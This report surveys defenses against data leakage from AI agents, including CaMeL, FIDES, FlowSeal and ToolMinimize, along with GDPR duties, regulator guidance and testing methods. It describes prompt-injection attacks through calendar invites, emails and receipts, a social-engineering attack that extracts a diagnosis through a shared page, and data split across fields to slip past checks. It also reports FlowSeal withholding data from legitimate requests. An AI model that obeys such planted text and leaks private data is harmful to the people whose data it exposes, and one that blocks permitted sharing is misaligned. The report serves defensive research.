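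An email assistant can satisfy the rule in three ways. It could read only messages from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run in a test environment without real data, which removes B. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or with a person's approval, which restricts C. An agent can also change which of these properties it has partway through a session. For example, it could research a subject on the open web and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Any injection from the web would still be in its context, but the agent couldn't send those files out. This works only if the agent can't leave the data where a later session could send it out.

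The rule doesn't distinguish between agents by how much private data they have. An agent with one date of birth and an agent with a whole mailbox both have property B, although a successful attack on the mailbox would do far more harm. Minimization therefore matters most for agents that need all three properties and rely on a person's approval. Meta acknowledges that users may approve a warning without thinking and that approval works poorly for background tasks. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

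### Planning before reading

An assistant that answers strangers' email from the user's own files needs all three properties. Giving planning and reading to separate models can make it safer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this as the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text, so the planning model can choose tools without ever seeing that text.

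CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, develops this into a full system. The planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short program. Ordinary software runs the program and stores each result in a variable that the planning model can't read. Suppose a user asks the agent to email today's schedule to her boss. The program reads the calendar, has the quarantined model format the entries, and sends the result to the boss's address. An attacker who plants instructions in a calendar invitation can't add a step or change the address, because the planning model finished writing the program before any software opened the calendar.

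The attacker can still change the text of the message, so the boss could receive anything the quarantined model was given. The program should therefore give that model only today's entries, not the whole year's.

To control such flows, CaMeL also records where every value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code uses this information to allow or refuse the call (*CaMeLoT*, 2026).

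In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested the separation of planning and reading with no data policies switched on. They split the AgentDojo tasks among small teams of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks for each of five models. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, with most of the gain coming from older models. The rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 1.5% to zero for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The attacks were the benchmark's standard ones, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks adapted to the target might still succeed against GPT-5.5.

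All the attacks that got past CaMeL succeeded when one agent handed work to another. The receiving agent treats the sender's message as its user's request, so untrusted text in that message reaches the receiving agent's planning model. Protecting each agent separately therefore doesn't protect the team of agents. When Peters-Gill and colleagues made the agents pass such text through a separate channel that the planning model couldn't read, no attack succeeded.

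The separation greatly reduces performance. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planning model has to write its program before it sees any data, so it can't adapt freely to what the data contains. *ToolFence* (2026) also reports that CaMeL ran significantly slower than defenses that only add a prompt or a filter.

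Turning on the data policies reduces task completion further. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with two models. It completed 67% and 71% of the tasks without policies, but 37.5% with them on either model, because the policies made many tasks impossible. The policies blocked every attack in the runs that finished. But even without policies, only 5 of 622 finished runs had let an attack through, so the policies removed only a small remaining risk on this benchmark.

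Garby and colleagues also explain why planning first stops so many attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a step that no sensible plan for the user's task would contain, such as a payment during a request to summarize transactions. In the other 47, the plan already included a tool the attacker could use. Data theft often falls into this smaller group because many tasks end with the agent sending a message.

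Their own agent, Randori, still completed 75% of the tasks with GPT-5.2 while its policies were on, because the planning model could declare in advance which untrusted data it would accept for a sensitive step. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't prevent this kind of attack, because the user has told the agent to follow the untrusted text.

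### Labels that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES uses the same separation but relies more heavily on labels, a technique called information-flow control. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a set of people who may read it. If a text draws on two sources whose permitted readers are $S_1$ and $S_2$, its own permitted readers are

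$$S = S_1 \cap S_2$$

The runtime lets the agent send the text to a set of recipients $R$ only if

$$R \subseteq S$$

A separate rule covers actions with consequences, such as sending a message or paying a bill. The runtime allows these only if untrusted text did not influence the decision to act.

Suppose Ben emails Ana and Chloe about the budget, and Ana asks her assistant to summarize the email and send the summary to Chloe. The email quotes a supplier's web page that contains a hidden instruction to send the text to an attacker.

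1. The runtime opens the email and labels its body untrusted, with Ana, Ben and Chloe as permitted readers. The planning model's context contains only trusted text so far, so the runtime puts the body in a variable and shows the model the variable's name.
2. The planning model asks a quarantined model for a summary. The hidden instruction may distort the summary, but the quarantined model has no tool for sending it. The runtime stores the summary in a new variable with the same label as the email.
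3. The planning model calls the message tool with Chloe as the recipient and the summary's variable as the text. The runtime allows this because the tool and the recipient came from Ana's request and Chloe is a permitted reader.

If the planning model had opened the email itself, its context would have become untrusted, and the hidden instruction could have made it address the message to the attacker. The runtime would have blocked the message, both because untrusted text had influenced the decision and because the attacker is not a permitted reader.

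Sometimes the planning model's next step depends on what a text contains. FIDES lets the planning model send the quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email requests a meeting. A yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, so a policy can allow the agent to act on it.

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The basic agent in the table has no variables or quarantined model.

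| | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |
| Office tasks completed | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel tasks completed | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking tasks completed | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack tasks completed | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The attack counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues checked by hand and judged harmless or wrongly scored. The label checks provided all the security, since they also stopped every attack on the basic agent. The variables and the quarantined model allowed the agent to complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise have blocked. Travel was an exception, because its policies permitted many actions even after the agent had read untrusted text, and GPT-4o often used the variables incorrectly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68%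 of the travel tasks.

Data minimization makes label checks less disruptive. Suppose Ana's assistant had also used a salary file that only Ana and Ben may read. Only Ana and Ben would then be allowed to read the summary, so the runtime would refuse to send it to Chloe. If the summary didn't need the salary file, keeping the file out of the assistant's context would protect the salaries and allow the runtime to send the summary to Chloe.

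Labels also have gaps. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its address lines, but the resulting list may be wrong if somebody has shared the email more widely. FIDES also tracks only data that the agent copies or transforms. For example, if the agent contacts one clinic rather than another because of a diagnosis, anyone who sees the choice may learn something about it. Garby and colleagues found similar gaps in CaMeL, where an attacker could learn a secret from steps the program skipped, or one bit at a time from repeated attempts.

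### Requests that contain no injection

CaMeL and FIDES mainly address planted instructions. An agent can also disclose too much to a person who simply asks, or include unnecessary details when it calls a legitimate service.

PrivacyChecker relies on the model's own judgment to prevent leaks. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes a prompt that makes the model list the sender, recipient, person concerned and type of data for each flow of information in a planned action, then decide whether to allow or withhold it. On the PrivacyLens benchmark, this cut GPT-4o's leakage from 33.06% to 8.32%. In a version with working email and document tools, leakage for OpenAI's o3 fell from 24.3% to 6.7% in tasks with two tools, and from 28.6% to 16.7% in tasks with three.

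An attacker can influence that judgment by writing part of what the model reads. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an agent that works for Jane and knows the mental health diagnosis of a man named Mark. Mark's ex-wife, Emily, wants the diagnosis. The agent's prompt requires it to check who is asking and get Mark's consent when somebody requests information. Emily shares a page and invites Jane to fill in her section. The model treats this as ordinary teamwork rather than a request for information, so it never starts the procedure. In tests of this attack, the agent leaked 52.2% of the sensitive items.

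In a subtler version, which leaked 75.6%, Emily lists true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to delete the false ones. She then learns which are true from what remains. A more careful procedure would not help much, because the model has to recognize a disclosure before it can apply any procedure, and Emily writes much of the text it relies on to do so.

Shim and colleagues built FlowSeal so that the check no longer depends on the agent recognizing anything. Each protected record carries a label naming its owner. Ordinary code intercepts every attempt to write or share and looks up the recipient. If the recipient is neither approved nor blocked, a separate model compares the outgoing content with the protected records the agent has read, and returns only "safe" or "blocked". This model is never given the conversation, so Emily's story about teamwork can't reach it directly.

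FlowSeal reduced leakage from 52.2% to 0.5% on the shared-page attack and from 75.6% to 2.3% on the deletion attack. A model still makes the final judgment, but code controls when the model is called. With only the interceptor switched off, leakage on the shared-page attack rose to 28.4%.

FlowSeal's protection came with only a small loss in harmless requests completed. It completed 72.4% of them, compared with 75.9% for the best prompt-based defense, which leaked 31.8% of items in the shared-page attack. Another prompt-based defense leaked 52.2% and completed only 44.7% of harmless requests. But none of these requests called for sensitive data. When Shim and colleagues tested legitimate requests for protected records, with an owner who would consent if asked, FlowSeal's agent shared only 32.7% of the items it should have shared, while agents with other defenses shared 61% to 86%. FlowSeal's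 agent shared less because it asked for consent less often.

In a small test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack extracted 34.7% of the sensitive items from an agent using PrivacyChecker and none from one using FlowSeal. PrivacyChecker's verdict was advisory in this test, so the agent could ignore it. PrivacyChecker also approved some disclosures because the attacker's page described them as coordinating treatment. Microsoft's results concern agents that over-share when nobody is trying to trick them, so this test doesn't contradict them.

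### Unnecessary details in tool calls

A model can also disclose data that a service doesn't need. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave three older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) 20 everyday tasks that mentioned personal matters. Between 81% and 88% of the models' tool calls contained sensitive data that the tool didn't need. When the prompt told the models to minimize such data and gave examples, 36% to 76% of calls still contained it. For instance, all three models put a therapist's name and the words "couples counseling" in the title of a calendar event.

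ToolMinimize rewrites the arguments of each tool call before the runtime executes the call. If a user asks about the weather near her oncologist's office, the agent might send the weather service the cancer center's name and full address. ToolMinimize would replace them with "New York, NY", which is all a forecast requires. It can also delete an optional field, substitute a harmless value, or shorten a precise value such as map coordinates.

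To measure the effect, Li and Xu give each call a privacy cost:

$$PC = \sum_j S_j \times E \times N_j$$

Here $S_j$ is the sensitivity of item $j$ on a scale from 1 to 4, $E$ ranges from 0.2 for a tool on the user's device to 1 for an outside company with no data agreement, and $N_j$ is 1 if the tool doesn't need the item and 0 if it does. The cancer center's name scores 4, and its street address and postal code score 3 each, so the original weather call totals 10 and the rewritten one totals 0.

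Rewriting calls from the three models cut their exposure score by 81% to 92%. That overstates the protection, because the score counts only the items that the software detects. The fastest version of the software found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as names and email addresses, and passed on the rest unchanged. Adding a name-recognition model raised this to 73.9%. When Li and Xu ran 20 tasks with simulated services, 16 still worked. The other four failed because they asked for directions and the software had removed the addresses.

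Both Shim et al. and Li and Xu exclude prompt injection from their threat models. A hijacked agent's messages would presumably still pass through FlowSeal's interceptor, but the agent could disguise the data to get it past the checking model. ToolMinimize failed to detect a value that had been split across several fields, and an attacker could inject instructions to split data this way. Neither system should be an operator's only defense for an agent that reads text from strangers.

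### When one protection fails

No measure covers every failure, so an operator needs to know which measures still work when another fails. This table is inferred from how each measure works, since none of these studies tested them all together.

| Failure | What can still limit the loss | What no longer helps |
|---|---|---|
| An injection takes over the model that holds the data | Less data in reach, recipient limits, reader labels | Privacy instructions, PrivacyChecker in the agent's prompt |
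| An approved service forwards data to an attacker | Less data in reach | Recipient limits, reader labels that include the service |
| A permitted recipient asks for too much | Less data in reach, FlowSeal, ToolMinimize | Recipient limits |
| Somebody labels a private file as public | Less data in reach, recipient limits | Reader labels, FlowSeal |
| The minimizer releases too much | Recipient limits, reader labels | The minimizer's cap on losses |
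| The user approves a bad request without reading it | Less data in reach | Human supervision |

Giving the agent less data helps in every row except the one where the minimizer fails, because it takes effect before anyone has to judge a message or a recipient. The submission check in *GapLeak* runs just before the data leaves, so it can catch some of what a minimizer wrongly released.

Combining two measures adds little protection if both depend on the same information. If a company takes both its approved recipients and its permitted readers from one staff directory, an attacker who gets an address into that directory defeats both. Likewise, if an attacker has already misled a model, the model's own check of whether its next message is safe is unreliable.

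The flu-shot agent doesn't need CaMeL or FIDES. The runtime can give it the user's name and date of birth, let it contact only the pharmacy's booking service, and ask the user about any other field. The more demanding designs suit an assistant that must read strangers' messages alongside private files and write to recipients nobody can list in advance. Neither approach protects the date of birth once the pharmacy has it.

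## What do privacy law and engineering practice require?

In Europe, a company that gives an agent access to personal data has a legal duty to limit what the agent receives, whether or not anyone attacks it. The law gives little detail on how to do this. Regulators and security bodies have started to fill in the details, but mostly with advice.

### The duty in the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places its main duties on the "controller", the organization that decides why and how to use personal data. For an office agent, the controller is normally the company that deploys it. Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Retrieving and consulting data both count as processing, so the rule covers loading a customer's record into a context window, even if the agent never mentions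 the record.

Which data is necessary depends on the purpose. Under the purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b), a controller must specify its purposes when it collects data and may not reuse the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. The furniture retailer needs only three fields to tell a customer when her sofa will arrive, but it could argue for nearly all forty if it defined its purpose as "customer service".

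Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection by design and by default. The controller must build data protection principles into a system both when choosing it and while running it, taking into account the available technology, the cost and the risk to people. By default, the system may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This default covers how much data the controller collects, how extensively it processes the data, how long it keeps them and who can access them. A support agent whose login gives it access to all 200,000 customer records is hard to reconcile with that default, even if the agent usually opens only one.

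These duties still apply after a user clicks "allow", because Article 5 applies whatever the legal basis for the processing. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), adds that a user or human supervisor can't take over the controller's responsibility for designing the processing and choosing a suitable agent.

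A breach of Article 5 of the GDPR can cost a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the limits for Article 25 are half that. But the GDPR protects only personal data, so it doesn't require a company to keep source code or merger plans away from an agent, although an attacker can also steal those through prompt injection.

### What is necessary when the task is open-ended?

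An expense claim has a clear purpose, but a user may also tell an agent to "keep my inbox under control", and almost any message could matter to that task. *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a report by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warns that organizations may set purposes too broadly in order to cover everything an agent might do. UK law uses the same definition of minimization, and the ICO says organizations shouldn't give agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future".

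Under Recital 39, an explanatory passage in the GDPR, a controller should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) gives the example of a company checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. The company could download the list, which would expose every guest, or ask the organizer about that one employee. An agent could make the narrower check with a tool that takes a name and returns yes or no.

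The AEPD also applies minimization to each operation within a task. An agent that answers email doesn't need the recipient's name while it checks the spelling, and it doesn't need to analyze the message while sending it.

A company can divide an open-ended task in the same way. The inbox agent could sort messages by sender and subject, open only those that need an answer, and request the calendar only when someone proposes a meeting. Each request would then have its own purpose. But a stranger's message can make a request seem necessary when it isn't, as the return form did in *GapLeak*, so the model that read the message shouldn't decide whether the request is justified.

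The people the ICO consulted disagreed about how much access an agent should have at the start. Many wanted users to choose the permitted data and systems in advance for each purpose. Others preferred broader initial access, because context helps an agent perform better and personalize its results. The ICO repeats that organizations may process only the data the purpose requires, but says it is unclear which technical measures will achieve both good results and appropriate processing.

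The law's wording doesn't settle whether data that makes an agent slightly better is "necessary", but a company can gather evidence by running the task with and without each field, much as Zhou and colleagues did with chatbot messages. If the agent works equally well without a date of birth, the company will struggle to justify including it. The law also requires data to be "adequate", so a company can withhold too much. For example, an agent that isn't given a patient's allergies might write "none known" on a clinic's form.

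### Where the regulators differ

The AEPD gives much more specific advice than the ICO. It tells controllers to define which services and data stores an agent may open for each purpose, on a need-to-know basis, and to make sure the restrictions work. It also adopts a version of Meta's Rule of Two, but treats it as a minimum for security and expects controllers to consider minimization as well.

The AEPD followed this with ten rules for the public, which Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) reported on October 27. The AEPD's *Asistentes y agentes de IA* explains that the more information an assistant has, the greater the damage if somebody tricks it. It advises users to connect one folder or calendar instead of a whole account, and to remove unneeded names from a document before sharing it. It also warns that limits written in a prompt don't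 replace permissions.

The ICO's report carries less weight. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the ICO published the report in January 2026 and said it was not guidance.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are there. On December 4, 2026, its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) warned that connecting an agent to email or private messages gives it access to personal data on an unprecedented scale, including data about the people the user corresponds with, who probably don't know about the agent. Several companies that had planned to train models on data that agents extracted from private messages have now committed not to. The statement deals only with training. The Commission is still assessing other issues, so the statement doesn't settle how much of a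 mailbox an agent may read to answer one message.

The AEPD notes that an agent using the same services as the travel administrator it replaces may process exactly the same data. The risks still differ, because hidden text in an email can hijack an agent but not an administrator. The AEPD accepts that the risks change, and says a controller must reassess them when it introduces an agent.

Other bodies have said less about minimization for agents or haven't finished their guidance. The Dutch data protection authority warned in February 2026 about highly autonomous agents with broad system access, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance*. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, drafted guidelines that cover agents and chatbot memory and planned to adopt them in November, according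 to *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026).

The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, has published a consultation draft on collecting web pages to train models. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) advises developers to exclude unneeded data before collection and then filter or disguise what remains. These minimization steps would suit an agent's context in the same order.

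None of these documents creates a new legal duty. Companies can comply with the GDPR in other ways, but the AEPD enforces it in Spain, so a company there that ignores the agency's advice should be ready to explain what it did instead. In *Data Minimization is Imperative for the Age of AI Agents*, Frischmann and Schneier (2026) call for robust minimization rules for agents, arguing that people now "consent" to data collection with a few mindless clicks. They mainly worry about companies that profit from personal data, not attackers who use prompt injection.

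### What security bodies recommend

Security standards are usually voluntary unless a contract or law requires them. This is true for private companies that use standards from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST worked on standards for AI agents in 2026.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free security advice, addresses the context window more directly. Its guidance, copied in Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet*, recommends minimizing sensitive data in the context, separating memory between users and sessions, and setting expiry times. The sample code sorts data into four classes and handles each differently.

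| Class | Examples | In the context | In logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Card numbers, health data | Removed | Removed |
| Confidential | Salaries, passwords | Partly masked | Removed |
| Internal | Drafts, company email addresses | Unchanged | Partly masked |
| Public | Everything else | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The scheme is a reasonable starting point, but developers shouldn't copy the code as is. The code masks a whole document when it finds a matching pattern, so an email containing "please be patient" is treated as health data and masked. It misses card numbers typed with spaces. The log filter hides any field named "password" but keeps a password in the body of an email.

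The sample code for human approval has a more serious bug. It compares the risk labels alphabetically, so "critical" and "high" both rank below "low". At the default setting, it automatically approves bank transfers and outgoing emails but holds file edits for review.

### Building the restrictions

Data minimization begins with a list of every source the agent's login can open, including shared folders, memory, logs and outside accounts. The AEPD recommends a catalog that records each source's format, owner and origin, with labels on whole files or single fields. Email and meeting notes take the most effort, because they lack a fixed format and contain data about many people.

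Staff who know the work then map each task to the fields it needs and the step that needs them. The agent has no access to anything missing from the map. This default matters most when systems change. If the personnel department adds a column for medical leave, the agent shouldn't see it until someone adds it to the map.

Using the least revealing form of each value that still works is a better rule than relying on sensitivity alone, as OWASP's classes do, because some tasks need a very sensitive value. The software could withhold the value, reduce it to yes or no, give a range or insert a placeholder, and show the real value only if none of these is enough. Sensitivity can then determine how much inconvenience the company accepts to avoid showing the real value.

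Context, memory and logs each need their own time limit. The runtime can start a new context for each claim or customer. For memory, the AEPD questions whether a support agent needs to store past customers' personal data at all. The agent can learn how to handle a broken sofa from an old complaint without remembering who complained. The system must also delete data when its time limit expires. OWASP's sample code stops loading memories after 24 hours, but they may still be in the store.

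A log with full prompts is a second copy of everything the agent has read, but logs are harder to minimize because security staff need them. OWASP recommends recording every tool call, and a company that reports a data breach under Article 33 of the GDPR must say, where possible, roughly how many people and records the breach affected.

The company can meet both needs by logging which records and fields entered the context, when they entered, and who received each message, but not the values. The AEPD similarly advises that components shared between activities, such as the language model, log only the origin and type of each request. Each activity can then have its own log with its own retention period. If an outside provider runs the model, the company has to secure these logging terms in the contract.

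### A reimbursement assistant

Suppose an employee photographs a taxi receipt and asks an assistant to file a claim. An assistant with access to her mailbox and personnel record could do this, but the task requires far less access. Any time limits in this example are illustrative, since the GDPR sets no fixed periods.

| Field | Need | Form shown to the model | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt image | To find the amount, date and merchant | Full image, shown to an isolated model with no other data | After extraction |
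| Amount, date, merchant | To fill in the claim | Full values | After filing |
| Employee and manager | To file the claim and request approval | [EMPLOYEE_1] and [MANAGER_1] | After approval |
| Earlier claims | To catch duplicates | "New" or "duplicate", from ordinary code | After filing |
| Home address | For mileage claims only | Distance in kilometers | After filing |
| Bank account | To pay the claim | Nothing, because the payroll system has it | Not applicable |
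| Log entry | To investigate a leak | Nothing | 90 days |

The accounting system keeps the finished claim for as long as tax law requires, but the assistant can't open it again.

The receipt is untrusted text, and anyone could print an instruction on it. The isolated model can leak only the receipt, which may still be sensitive if it comes from a pharmacy. An instruction could reach the main model through the merchant's name, so the runtime should limit that field's length and permitted characters. Even if an instruction gets through, the attacker can get only one claim's details, provided the runtime restores the placeholders only for the claims system. The attacker could still inflate the amount, so the manager has to compare the claim with the receipt.

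### Testing what leaves

An engineer can measure the reachable scope without running the model, using a script that logs in as the agent and tries to open every source on the list. If the script can read the personnel database, a hijacked agent can too, however well the agent behaves in tests.

Engineers can plant fake records to see what data leaves when the agent runs. They invent an employee with a unique bank account, address and diagnosis, and put different values in the database, mailbox, memory and logs, so that any value found in an outgoing request identifies the source of the leak. The records must look real, because the label on a token changed whether GPT-4o leaked it in Rahman and Kim's tests. Searching for exact values will miss encoded or reworded copies, so engineers should also check common encodings and read a sample of messages.

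A marked record that no task needs can stay in the live system as an alarm. If the agent opens it, either the agent has strayed from its task or the access rules have failed.

The engineer then attacks the system through every place where strangers can write, such as receipts, emails, calendar invitations and file names. Some tests should use only a form that asks for too much information, with no injection. The results should show which marked values arrived, not just how many attacks succeeded. Even if 300 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could be as high as 1%.

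The AEPD recommends keeping a fixed set of test cases with known correct results, so a company can check for deviations after each change. The set should include legitimate tasks for every field on the map, or the company won't notice when a restriction blocks real work. The AEPD also warns against adding safeguards without evidence that they work, which it calls "security theatre".

### Results from real deployments

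No company appears to have published figures comparing how much data leaked from a working agent before and after minimization. Docker and Google have described how their products limit an agent's access to keys and websites, but these descriptions don't measure theft. Lodha and colleagues studied a working accounting system but did not measure leakage.

Laboratory tests don't yet fill this gap. Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that tests an agent across databases, documents, tools and memory under a single privacy policy. They also cite a survey which found that most data-science agents it covered had no explicit trust or safety mechanisms at release.
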